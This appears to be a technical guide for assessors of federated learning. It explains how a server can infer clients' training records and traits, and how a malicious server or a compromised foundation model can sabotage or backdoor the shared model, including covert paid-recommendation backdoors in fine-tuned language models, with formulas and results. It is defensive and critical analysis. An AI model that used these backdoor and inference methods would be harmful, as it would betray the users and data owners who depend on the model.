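In membership inference, the server tries to find out whether a client trained on a record that the server already has. It needs only a yes or no, so this may work even when the server can't reconstruct the client's records, for instance when the client has thousands of them.

Detecting that a person's record was used in training can be harmful on its own. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model trained on patients with a certain disease, where learning that someone's record was in the training set also reveals their diagnosis. The server needs the record itself to run the test, not just the person's name, so the most likely attacker already has a copy, such as an insurer that holds a patient's scan but not the diagnosis.

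Membership tests can also help the people whose data was used, for example by showing that someone trained a model on health records without permission. In *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024) designed an auditing test that takes little computation. It tracks how fast the model's loss and similar measures change on a record from round to round.

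### True and false positives

The server computes a score for the record and labels it a member if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the server labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Results at low false positive rates matter most, because a server usually has many more candidates than there are members. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and the server tests all 100,000 people in the town. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, the test picks out 800 patients and 9,900 other people, so a positive result is correct only 7.5% of the time. A stricter threshold might find 300 of the patients, but with a false positive rate of 0.1% it would pick out 99 other people, and a positive result would be correct 75% of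 the time.

Many studies instead report accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, where guessing is right 50% of the time. Others report the AUC, the chance that a test gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. Neither figure shows how a test performs at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Measuring that takes thousands of non-members. If a test makes no mistakes on 100 non-members, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

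The non-members must also resemble the members. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that tests on large pre-trained language models often seem to work only because the two groups come from different distributions. If all the members were clinic letters from 2025 and all the non-members were from 2015, a test could tell them apart by wording without detecting membership.

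### Comparing gradients

The server has the candidate record, so it can compute that record's gradient at the model it sent out. If the client trained on the record, this gradient is one of those that make up the update. The server can check by taking the dot product of the gradient and the update, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

In the ideal case, every record's gradient has length 1 and points in a random direction. Let c be the candidate's gradient and u the client's update, the average over a batch of B records. If the candidate is record 1, then

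c · u = 1/B + (1/B) · Σᵢ₌₂ᴮ c · gᵢ

The 1/B term appears only if the record is in the batch, because c · c = 1, and the other terms are noise. With d parameters, two random directions have a dot product of about 1/√d, which is 0.001 for a million parameters. In a batch of 32, these products partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √32 × 0.001 = 0.0057. Dividing by 32 gives a noise level of 0.00018. A member's dot product is close to 1/32, or 0.031, which is about 177 times the noise. In general this ratio is √(d/B), so with a million parameters and a batch of 10,000, a member's dot product would still be about ten times the noise.

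Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023), in *Effective Passive Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Against Overparameterized Models*, found that when an image classifier has far more parameters than it needs and generalises well, its gradients can behave much like independent random vectors. They used this property to build two membership inference attacks that need no private records and no change to the protocol. Both attacks worked better on networks with more surplus parameters.

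Real gradients are often correlated, because most records push the model in partly the same direction. Suppose any two records' gradients have a dot product of ρ instead of roughly zero. A non-member then scores about ρ, and a member scores about

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

With ρ = 0.9 and a batch of 32, this value is 0.900 for a non-member and 0.903 for a member. But ρ differs between candidates, since an ordinary record has more in common with the rest of the data than an unusual one. A difference of 0.01 in ρ would be enough to hide the effect of membership.

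### Using other clients as a comparison

*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing clients with each other. A candidate that resembles everyone's data has a high similarity to every client's update, so the server checks whether the candidate's similarity to the target's update is unusually high. In each round, the server fits a bell curve to the similarities for the other clients. The score is the fraction of the area under the curve that lies below the target's value. If the others average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the target's value is 0.015, the score is 0.994. The server averages these scores over all rounds and compares the result with a threshold.

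Before fitting the curve, the server discards any client more than three standard deviations above the mean, in case that client also holds the record. With ten clients, the usual number in the tests, this step can't remove anyone, because one of nine values can't be more than 2.83 standard deviations above their mean. This hardly matters if only one client holds each record, as the method assumes.

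The table shows the share of members that each test found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The two cosine tests come from Li and colleagues and compare only the directions of the gradients. FedMIA can use either the cosine or the candidate's loss.

| Network and pictures | Cosine | Cosine, averaged over rounds | FedMIA with loss | FedMIA with cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 7.3% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 67.0% |
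| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5.5% | 44.0% | 57.4% | 68.7% |
| AlexNet, skin diseases | 9.5% | 41.0% | 48.2% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-18, skin diseases | 0.7% | 19.9% | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Diffusion model, CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.0% |

These clients held 1,000 to 10,000 pictures each and trained for up to 300 rounds, so the results are a serious concern for hospitals that take part throughout training but much less relevant to a phone that joins once. The diffusion model, an image generator, leaked far less, but its clients uploaded only short lists of numbers that serve as prompts.

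The same experiments show that the AUC can be misleading. On skin diseases with AlexNet, an older test that follows the loss over rounds had an AUC of 0.94, against 0.87 for FedMIA with cosine. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the older test found 22.8% of members, while FedMIA found 62.3%.

When each client held pictures from only a few classes, FedMIA found more than 98% of members, but the older loss test also found over 95%. Zhu, Li and colleagues point out that if a client has only one class, the label alone is a strong clue to membership. A high score in that case may reflect only what kind of records the client has. An assessor should therefore choose non-members from the same classes as the client's records.

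More local training also made members easier to detect. An operator who adds local steps to prevent reconstruction could make membership inference easier.

### Raising the loss on one record

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to tell whether a record was in a client's training data, using the record's gradients, losses and predictions on the models that the client returned. Training pushes the gradients of the client's own records towards zero, so they tend to be smaller than those of other records.

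With AlexNet and CIFAR-100, the attack was right 57.4% of the time when the server used five rounds between the 5th and 25th, and 85.1% when it used five between the 100th and 300th. Most reconstruction attacks work best early in training, so an assessor who tests only early models could miss this kind of leak.

Nasr and colleagues also tried two ways for the server to interfere. In the first, the server changes the model to raise its loss on the candidate:

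w ← w + γ · ∇ℓ(w; x, y)

Here γ controls the size of the change. If the client has the record, its training quickly lowers the loss again. If it doesn't, the loss and the gradient stay high, and they rise further when the server repeats the change in later rounds. In the second method, the server isolates the client: it stops including other clients' updates in the model it sends. The client's model then memorises more of the client's data.

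The table gives the accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, with four clients:

| Network and data | Passive | Raising the loss | Isolating the client | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| Fully connected, hospital discharges | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| Fully connected, shopping records | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% |

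Raising the loss added only about three points. That is close to the chance variation expected with the 200 records used to test this attack, but the gain appears in all four rows.

The hospital test's 71.7% accuracy is less alarming than it looks. If errors were equally common among members and non-members, the test would pick out 717 of the clinic's 1,000 patients in the earlier example, along with about 28,000 other people. A stricter threshold might make the test more useful, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many patients the test would then find.

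The attacker also had the advantage of already knowing half of each client's records, from which it learned what members look like. This may not have mattered much, because on finished models, a version of the attack that didn't know which records were members was at most about three percentage points less accurate.

### Building a detector into the model

A malicious server can get a clearer answer by building a detector for one record into the model. *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2022) did this for networks with ReLU. After a single training step, the server could tell whether one chosen picture was among thousands of training pictures. The few failures revealed duplicate pictures in two standard datasets.

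Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, train a neuron to fire only for the candidate. A first-layer neuron has only a flat boundary, so the server uses one in the second fully connected layer, whose boundary can bend. It looks for first-layer weights W and second-layer weights h such that

h · ReLU(W · x) > 0 only when x is the candidate

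The server finds these weights by training on its own similar data, with the candidate record labelled 1 and everything else 0. If the neuron's gradient in the client's update isn't zero, the server concludes that the client has the record. This worked nearly 100% of the time on batches of 20 to 100 pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the attack against local differential privacy. In their version, the client adds noise to each record before training on it, and a smaller ε means more noise. The server knows how the client adds the noise, so it trains the neuron on many noisy copies of the candidate. At ε = 5 or more, the server was right at least 77% of the time. This is within the mathematical guarantee, which allows a success rate of up to 99% at ε = 5. At ε between 3 and 4, the success rate was still at least 67% for faces, 62% for CIFAR-10 and 58% for ImageNet. At ε = 1 or 2,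 the noise badly damaged the model.

The success rate here is the average of two figures, the share of members and the share of non-members that the server classified correctly. On ImageNet with ε of 4 or less, the neuron fired for at least half of the non-members, so it would be useless for screening a town. The client added its noise to features extracted from each picture rather than to the gradient, so these results don't show how well the attack would work against noisy gradients.

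### Language models

For text, the simplest test uses the words in a batch, which the server can read from the gradient of a trainable embedding layer. Melis and colleagues answered "member" if every word of the candidate text appeared in the batch. This never missed a member, but on reviews of health services, the share of "member" answers that were correct fell from 92% for batches of 32 to 62% for batches of 512, because large batches contain most of the common words. Clients that fine-tune a language model often freeze the embedding layer, which blocks this test.

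Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, found that comparing gradients also works poorly on these models, because different texts give highly correlated gradients. Their method, ProjRes, starts like *DAGER*, by using a layer's gradient to find the space that the layer's inputs span. The server runs the candidate through the model to get its representation f, finds the closest point f′ in that space, and adds up the absolute differences:

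r = ‖f − f′‖₁

The value of r is close to zero for a member. If a batch contains only the records x₁ = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and x₂ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) from earlier sections, both have r = 0, while the point (1, 0, 0) has r = 0.90. The test measures distance from the space, not similarity to the update, so it can separate texts whose representations point in almost the same direction.

The table gives the AUC of ProjRes on clients that trained adapters with batches of 16, with the best of seven older tests in brackets:

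| Model | CoLA (single sentences) | SST-5 (short film comments) | Yelp (customer tips) | IMDB (long film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.00 (0.75) | 1.00 (0.71) | 0.89 (0.61) | 0.81 (0.74) |
| GPT2-Large | 1.00 (0.70) | 1.00 (0.72) | 0.88 (0.56) | 0.82 (0.66) |
| Llama3-8B | 1.00 (0.57) | 1.00 (0.58) | 0.94 (0.55) | 0.73 (0.55) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 (0.59) | 1.00 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.54) | 0.87 (0.66) |

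As with *DAGER*, long texts and large batches are harder, because more tokens span more of the space. On Qwen with SST-5, the AUC was 1.00 for batches of up to 64 and about 0.95 for 256. The figures for larger batches look unreliable. In all five configurations, the figures for 384 match those for 640, and the figures for 512 match those for 786, which suggests a copying error.

The comparison with older tests is fairest for BERT and GPT-2. Deng and colleagues lacked the memory to run the other two models in full, so they used only the first two layers of each, at least when measuring computational requirements. If they did the same in the main tests, that would have disadvantaged tests that rely on the model's loss.

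Each AUC comes from only 100 members and 100 non-members, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of how well the attack works at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The clients also sent a single gradient each round, so the results may not hold for clients that take many local steps. The abstract says that ProjRes works despite strong differential privacy, but in the tests it did little better than guessing once the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, a level that also ruined the model.

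Jiang and Shen (2026), in *FISGuard*, propose a defence against ProjRes. Before training, the defence uses public data to fix a projection that reduces each representation to a few numbers, and clients train only the part of the model after it. The gradient of that part can then cover the whole of this small space, so members and non-members both fit inside it. The defence brought the AUC of ProjRes close to 0.5 in most settings, but a server could still try tests based on other clues, such as the loss.

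Federated fine-tuning may be riskier than training on huge collections of web text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* explains that fine-tuning uses much smaller datasets and often repeats them several times, so the model memorises more of each record.

### Traits unrelated to the task

An update can also reveal traits of the client's data that are unrelated to the model's task. Melis and colleagues showed how an attacker with some data of its own can detect them. The attacker computes gradients on batches with and without the trait, trains a classifier to tell the two apart, and applies the classifier to the client's updates.

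When the shared model was trained to recognise gender in photographs, this attack detected batches of people in sunglasses with an AUC of 1.0 and batches of people in eyeglasses with an AUC of 0.94. On reviews of health services, it identified the doctor's speciality almost perfectly, although the model was trained only to predict the rating. It could also often detect a particular person in a batch when half the photographs showed other people, and identify the rounds in which that person appeared. A server could use this to learn when someone entered a client's life, or when the client started seeing a certain kind of doctor.

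The attacker in these tests was another participant. With only two participants, it could work out the victim's update exactly. With 12, the AUC fell to about 0.8 because the attacker saw only a sum of updates. A server that receives each update separately could run the same attack without this limitation.

The test can fail if the model doesn't represent the trait internally. In tests with federated averaging, the attack detected two people's faces but missed two others. The attacker also needs suitable examples, which are easy to find for glasses but harder to find for one particular person. An assessor should therefore choose the traits whose exposure would do the most harm and test each one separately. A result for sunglasses is weak evidence of whether a hospital's updates reveal its patients' ethnicity.

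The server can also combine updates with public information. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) describes attackers who infer attributes such as gender or religion from a client's published ratings and its messages to the server.

### Which client held a record

In source inference, the server tries to determine which client a training record came from. If several hospitals train a model together and the server already knows that a patient's record was in the combined data, identifying the hospital could reveal where the patient lives or what treatment they had.

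*Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, describes an attack under FedAvg that identifies which client holds a record without disturbing the training. The survey calls the server malicious, but Zhu, Li and colleagues call it honest-but-curious, which seems more accurate because the server only observes. If the server sees each client's model, a simple approach is to run a membership test on every model and pick the client with the highest score. An assessor should include records that two clients share, since a patient may have visited two hospitals and the test would then have two correct answers.

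A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates can still use timing to infer whose data it is detecting. If a person's photographs first show up in the updates just after a new client joins, that client is the likely source.

### Typical examples

Model inversion starts from a trained model and looks for an input that the model strongly associates with a class. If pₖ(x) is the probability that the model gives to class k, the attacker looks for the x that maximises

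log pₖ(x) − λ · R(x)

where R again penalises unnatural data. The formula contains no client update. Gradient inversion looks for the particular records behind one update, whereas model inversion looks for anything that the model considers a good example of the class.

The result therefore depends on what the class contains. If each class is one person, a typical face looks like that person and so resembles the training photographs. If the class is "female", Melis and colleagues show that the result is a generic female face, which doesn't reveal whether any particular woman was in the data. They argue that a useful classifier has to reveal what its classes look like, so this alone isn't a breach. That seems right for broad classes such as gender. But when the class is a named person, a recognisable face can do harm even if no such photograph existed.

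*Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (2018) describes a server that tries to recover what one client's examples look like. It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network generates pictures and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The second network also learns to recognise which client a picture comes from, which steers the generator towards the target's data. The server doesn't disturb the training, so the clients notice nothing. The attack produced recognisable samples for a chosen client on handwritten digits and on AT&T, a small set of face images.

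Both collections are easy targets because all the pictures in a class look alike. A good picture of a 9 resembles every 9 in the training set, including other clients' 9s. The generated pictures would show that the attack had learned something about one client only if they were closer to that client's pictures than to other clients' pictures of the same class.

The same caution applies to a more recent test by Zhu, Li and colleagues, who generated pictures from the prompts that clients of a diffusion model had uploaded. The generated pictures looked very similar to training pictures that FedMIA had identified as members. But FedMIA found only 3.0% to 4.5% of members on these models at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the examples shown may not be typical. An assessor can test the resemblance by mixing a client's pictures with unused ones from the same class and asking people which one the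 generated picture matches best.

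## Testing whether the server can ruin or backdoor the shared model

The earlier tests measure what a server can learn about its clients. A malicious server can also damage the shared model, either by making it useless or by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It is more useful to test how much damage the server could do before anyone noticed than to test whether it could do any, because in a basic system the server writes the model's parameters in every round. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) write in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* that an attacker who controls the central machine "can write whatever it wants to the final model".

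### Reversing the gradient

In every round, the server moves the parameters against some direction d:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · dₜ

An honest server sets d to the average of the clients' gradients, which estimates the true gradient ∇f(wₜ). For a small step, the loss changes by about

−η · (∇f(wₜ) · dₜ)

so it falls only if the dot product is positive. In other words, the direction that the server applies has to agree, at least roughly, with the true gradient.

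Suppose the model has one parameter, w, and the loss is w²/2, which is smallest at w = 0. The gradient is w, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each honest step multiplies w by 0.9, so after 50 steps the error is about 0.5% of its starting value. If the server flips the sign of the gradient, each step multiplies w by 1.1, and after 50 steps the error is about 117 times its starting value. Because the loss depends on the square of w, it is then nearly 14,000 times its starting value.

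The server can also stop the model from learning without reversing the gradient. If it sets d to zero, the model doesn't change. If it makes the gradient 25 times too large, each step turns w into −1.5w, so the error grows by half in every round.

Clients have a much harder time doing this. Suppose 20 of 100 clients flip their gradients and all the true gradients are equal. The average is then 0.6w, and the error still shrinks to 4.5% after 50 steps. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, give the condition for reversing the average. If M of K clients are malicious and each sends −ε times the average honest update, the overall direction reverses only when

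ε > K/M − 1

The server can reverse the averaged update by flipping its sign, whereas a single attacker among 100 clients would have to send an update in the opposite direction more than 99 times as large as the honest average.

### Damage that looks like ordinary training

A small bias in the gradient is harder to notice than a flipped gradient, which makes every client's loss visibly rise. Suppose the server adds 0.2 to the gradient in every round, starting from w = 1. The parameter is almost exactly zero after 17 steps, then passes zero and settles near −0.2. It converges as smoothly as it would in honest training, but to the wrong value. The dot product is positive for the first 17 steps and negative afterwards, so checking it only in the early rounds would not reveal the bias.

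*PRoVeFL* (2026), a proposal for verifiable aggregation, notes that a malicious or compromised server can also give some clients too much weight, drop honest clients' updates, or alter updates before combining them. Skewed weights can do harm even if every update is genuine. Suppose hospital A's data fits best at w = 1 and hospital B's at w = 3, and each hospital's loss is half the squared distance from its best value. With equal weights, the model settles at 2 and both hospitals have a loss of 0.5. If the server gives A 90% of the weight, the model settles at 1.2, A's loss falls to 0.02, and B's rises to 1.62. Hospital B would see that the model fits its data poorly, but this also happens in honest training when a client's patients are unusual.

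The server can also hand out stale models, so that clients compute gradients on an old model and the server applies them to the current one. In the example with the loss w²/2, training overshoots but still reaches the minimum if the models are up to 15 rounds old. If they are 16 or more rounds old, the error grows. An operator could plausibly blame either result on slow connections.

Finally, the server can send one client a worse model, such as an early version or a copy with added noise. If the other clients receive the proper model, their tests won't detect this. The server can still use the victim's data by having the victim help train the proper model and sending it the worse one only at the end.

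### Why robust aggregation does not help

The usual defence against poisoned updates is to replace the average with a rule that one bad value can't move far. If five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −50, the average is −9.2 but the median is 1.0. Krum, a well-known rule, selects the one update closest to a set number of its neighbours. Another rule uses the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

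A malicious server can simply skip such a rule, or it can compute the median correctly and then write something else into the model.

Research on poisoning defences usually assumes that the server is honest. *FLAegis* (2025) assumes that the aggregator is trustworthy and uncompromised, and *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) assumes that the server runs in a secure environment. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still defined poisoning as an attack by untrusted clients. A defence can be useful under these assumptions, but the server's operator can't cite it as protection against a malicious server.

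A malicious server could use robust aggregation as an excuse for ignoring a client. If one hospital's contributions never counted, the operator could say that the rule had discarded them as unusual. This would be believable, since Li, Ngai and Voigt found that all eight rules they tested worked much worse when clients had different kinds of data, and that some failed even without an attacker. An operator that discards updates should therefore be able to show which ones it discarded and why.

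With cryptography, clients can check the server's result instead of trusting it. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026), for example, proposes such a check, assuming that no client helps the server cheat.

### Replicating the server

Another approach is to spread the server's job over several machines and tolerate a few malicious ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues designed ByzSGD to do this. ("Byzantine" is the standard term for machines that may misbehave in any way.) Every client sends its gradient to all the servers. Each server updates its own copy of the model and sends it to all the clients, which take the median of the copies they receive. If a client receives 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 117 for one parameter, the median is 0.505, so the false value has almost no effect.

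The honest servers' copies drift apart because messages arrive at different times and each server may use a different set of gradients, so the servers periodically exchange models and take a median themselves. The usual way to replicate a server is to make the machines agree on the order of every update, which keeps all copies identical. El-Mhamdi and colleagues rejected this because the machines would have to repeatedly exchange lists of numbers that can run to several hundred megabytes.

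To tolerate f malicious servers, ByzSGD needs at least 3f + 2 servers in total, which means five for one malicious server and eight for two. It also needs at least 3m + 1 clients to tolerate m malicious ones. Other conditions are harder to meet in federated learning:

- The proof assumes that the training data is spread evenly among the clients, which is rarely true of hospitals or phones.
- Every machine must be able to verify who sent a message, and the attacker must not be able to create fake machines. If the operator registers the clients, it may be able to break this condition.
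- The limit on malicious servers only means something if different parties run them. Five servers under one company's control are, for this purpose, one server.

The protection also slows training. ByzSGD converged with about 32% overhead compared with ordinary training. Its throughput overhead was 24–176% when the machines worked in step and 28–220% when they didn't. *Genuinely distributed Byzantine machine learning* (2022), the journal version, reports the same figures for an implementation in two common machine-learning frameworks.

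Replication also weakens privacy, because in the basic design every server receives every client's gradient. A hospital worried about one curious server would have to worry about five. Huang (2026) studied a related risk in a Delft doctoral thesis, *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*. Clients used the same data for several learning tasks at once, each with its own server. Colluding servers could combine the updates from different tasks and reconstruct the data much better than one server could alone.

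This result doesn't transfer directly to ByzSGD, where a client sends the same gradient to every server and colluding servers therefore gain nothing by comparing their copies. The thesis is better evidence about cases where a hospital joins several projects with the same records. It doesn't show whether a server can ruin the model, since it treats sabotage as a threat from clients and data theft as the threat from servers.

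### Who would ruin a model they run?

Most operators pay for the training and want a model that works, which is probably one reason researchers have studied sabotage by the server so little. But the party that runs the server isn't always the one that benefits from the model. Several hospitals might hire a cloud company to run the server when that company also sells its own diagnostic software, and it would gain if the joint model were slightly worse than its product. In a group of banks, the member that hosts the server could bias the fraud detector in favour of its own customers.

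An operator might also want to send a poor model to one client, for example after a payment dispute. An insider with a grudge or an intruder demanding a ransom could want the whole model to fail, and would have less reason to be subtle. An assessor should ask who runs the server, who uses the model and whether the two compete. If one organisation does both, general sabotage seems unlikely unless someone else gets access.

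A malicious server has more reasons to backdoor a model than to ruin it, because a backdoored model keeps working for everyone else. A fraud detector could ignore payments that carry a certain reference, or an assistant could recommend whichever company paid to be recommended.

### From model replacement to DABS

Backdoor tests measure the attack success rate and the loss of clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. The loss of clean accuracy is how much worse the model does on ordinary inputs, and a stealthy attacker wants it to be close to zero.

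Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* how one client can plant a backdoor. The client trains a model X that contains the backdoor and then exaggerates its update to survive the averaging. If the server averages m updates equally and the other clients' changes nearly cancel, as they do late in training, the attacker sends

m · (X − wₜ)

and the new shared model is approximately X. Suppose the parameter is 2, the attacker wants it to be 5, and ten clients take part. The attacker sends a change of 30 instead of 3.

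A single attacker chosen in one round reached 100% success on the backdoor. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker needed to control only 8 of them to reach 50% success, while one who could poison only the training data needed 400. More realistic tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that these figures may be close to the best case for a malicious client.

A malicious server's main difficulty is that it lacks the clients' data, which it might need in order to add a backdoor without spoiling the rest of the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *DABS*, which they describe as the first study of backdoors planted by the server. The server trains a very narrow network, just one unit wide in each layer, to respond only to the trigger. If s is this small network, T(x) is the input x with the trigger added and a is a large target value, the server minimises

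Σ [ s(x)² + λ · (s(T(x)) − a)² ]

The first term keeps the output near zero on ordinary pictures, and the second makes it large when the trigger is present. The weight λ balances the two. The formula uses no labels, and the pictures need not resemble the clients' data. The server then replaces a few ordinary units in the shared model with the narrow network, so that its output pushes the prediction towards the chosen class.

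Sun and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, with CIFAR-10 divided among 100 clients. Ten clients took part in each round, and each client had 500 pictures. The server trained the narrow network on Tiny ImageNet and used a white patch as the trigger. It waited until the shared model had converged, at around round 50 with evenly spread data and round 100 with uneven data, and then repeated the swap every ten rounds. The table shows the final success rates, with the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points in brackets:

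| Attack | Evenly spread data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| One client poisons its data | 100% (1.75) | 0.02% (5.98) |
| One client swaps in the narrow network | 99.92% (0.93) | 84.08% (3.28) |
| The server swaps it in once, at the end | 96.84% (3.29) | 100% (0.28) |
| The server swaps it in every ten rounds (DABS) | 100% (0.42) | 100% (0.17) |

The client attacks succeeded 9–13% of the time when the trigger was a small logo, while both server attacks succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The single swap lowered accuracy by 7.85 points with evenly spread data and by 0.54 points with uneven data.

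Sun and colleagues consider the loss from the single swap unacceptable. That is fair for evenly spread data, but a loss of 0.28 or 0.54 points would hardly stop an attacker. Repeated swaps may do better because clients keep training the rest of the network around the new part. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since the server picked the units to replace at random and the tables give only one final figure for each attack. Chance could also have affected the results of the client attacks, whose success rose and fell sharply from round to round.

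The study tested only one network on one set of small images. Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack is difficult to detect, but they measured only accuracy and didn't try any method for finding backdoors. A client that compared successive models might well notice the same few units changing abruptly every ten rounds. The results show that a server can plant a backdoor without any client data, which is enough for an assessor to take the threat seriously. They provide little evidence of how long the backdoor would go unnoticed.

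### Paid recommendations in language models

A language model that answers questions is harder to backdoor, because its answers have to stay fluent and relevant. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that takes money from an outside company. When a user asks a medical assistant to suggest a clinic, it gives a reasonable answer that also recommends the company's clinic.

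The server trains honestly until the last round, then fine-tunes the final model on examples that contain the recommendation. To create suitable examples, it first recovers words from the clients' updates with a method related to *DAGER*, then has another language model turn them into questions and answers. The results in the table, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, show why this step matters. An AI judge scored the answers to ordinary questions out of 10.

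| Examples used to plant the backdoor | Attack success | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | – | 7.7 |
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.7 |
| Taken from a different public medical collection | 32% | 5.8 |
| The clients' real data | 95% | 7.5 |
| Rebuilt from the clients' updates | 95% | 7.0–7.4 |

A privacy leak can therefore help a server plant a better backdoor. The advantage of leaked data over invented examples may be smaller if the attacker invents them more carefully, because these came from a model that was given only the general subject.

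Zhu, Dai and colleagues describe the success rate as nearly 100%. In the main tests, it was at least 88% for Llama. For Qwen3, a model of the same size, it was only 75–78% on mental-health and legal questions when clients trained all the parameters, and planting the backdoor with the clients' real data did not raise it. When users phrased the request differently, Llama's success rate was 84–92%. The tests used 100 questions for each collection, so differences of a few points mean little.

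The attack succeeded 98–100% of the time even when secure aggregation let the server see only sums of client updates, because hiding individual updates doesn't prevent the server from editing the final model. The attack added about an hour and a half of computing to nine minutes of ordinary aggregation.

The study calls its server "protocol-compliant", but no honest protocol includes secretly fine-tuning the final model. Zhu, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a real operator would often have easier options, such as editing the model directly or adding hidden instructions when it answers users. An audit of the training alone would miss these changes if the operator also runs the finished service. A server can also plant a hidden function that steals client data, such as the altered adapter in *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026).

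### Backdoors that arrive with a foundation model

An honest server can also pass on a backdoor without knowing it. The backdoor can come from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that a project uses as its starting point or to generate artificial training data. Li, Wang and colleagues studied a server that obtains a language model with hidden malicious instructions in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023). The language model produces artificial examples, some with a trigger and a false label. The server trains the first version of the shared model on these examples and sends that version to every client.

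After 50 rounds of honest training, the backdoor worked on 94–99.8% of texts with the trigger, but it was less effective on images. Every client's data was clean and every update looked normal, so a defence that searches for suspicious clients would find none.

In a later study, *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024), the server uses the poisoned artificial data in every round of training to transfer knowledge between the clients' models, which also reinforces the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor's success rate was 82–96%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 3 points. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) describes the same method for clients that each use a different type of model.

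Without the reinforcement, when the server used the poisoned data only to create the first model, the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 gradually fell to about 10% as clients trained on clean data. When the server used clean data at the start and poisoned data afterwards, the backdoor took 40 rounds to reach full strength. In the 2023 text experiments, by contrast, a backdoor planted only at the start survived 50 rounds, possibly because the text models learned in much smaller steps during federated training. Ordinary training therefore doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

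Li, Wu and Wang tried seven defences, and none was adequate. They consider pruning the most effective. Each client runs clean records through the finished model to find units that hardly respond, and the system removes those units. With pruning, the attack still succeeded 62–87% of the time on images. In their table, two other defences did better than pruning on CIFAR-100 with uneven data and a few clients. Limiting the size of updates reduced the success rate to 46%, and adding noise as well reduced it to 44%, compared with 65% for pruning. However, both lowered accuracy by about 4 points, while pruning lowered it by 2.

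Poisoned data can also enter through honest clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) looked at clients that fine-tune language models on unchecked data from third parties. Poisoned samples scattered among the clients made up less than 10% of the data, but the backdoor worked more than 85% of the time, and defences designed for malicious clients failed. A backdoor therefore doesn't prove that the server planted it. An assessor would need records of what the server did and of where the starting model and the artificial data came from.

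### What a client can test

The simplest test is for the client to keep some records out of training and evaluate every model it receives on them. This will reveal a flipped gradient within a few rounds. The client should also check important groups separately, such as patients with a rare disease, because a model can do well on average and still fail them. A model that the client trained alone provides a useful minimum standard for the shared one.

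Small losses are much harder to detect. If a model is right 85% of the time, its measured accuracy on 500 records will typically vary by about 1.6 points by chance. The loss in the DABS test was 0.42 points with evenly spread data. A client would need about 29,000 records to reduce the chance variation to half that loss, although it would need fewer if it tested the old and new models on the same records.

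A client that sees two successive models can also check the direction of the change by computing the dot product of its own gradient at the first model with wₜ − wₜ₊₁. If the result is negative round after round, the server may be working against the client. But an honest server can produce the same result when clients differ. In the earlier example with two hospitals, an honest server that moves w from 2.5 towards 2 moves it away from hospital B's best value of 3. A negative result is stronger evidence if most clients get one.

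The size of the change is another clue. In the test by Zhu, Dai and colleagues, the final update, which contained the backdoor, was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as the average honest one. They point out that an attacker could deliberately keep its update small. It could probably also spread the change over several rounds. An unusually large update is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a normal-sized one is only weak evidence that there is no backdoor.

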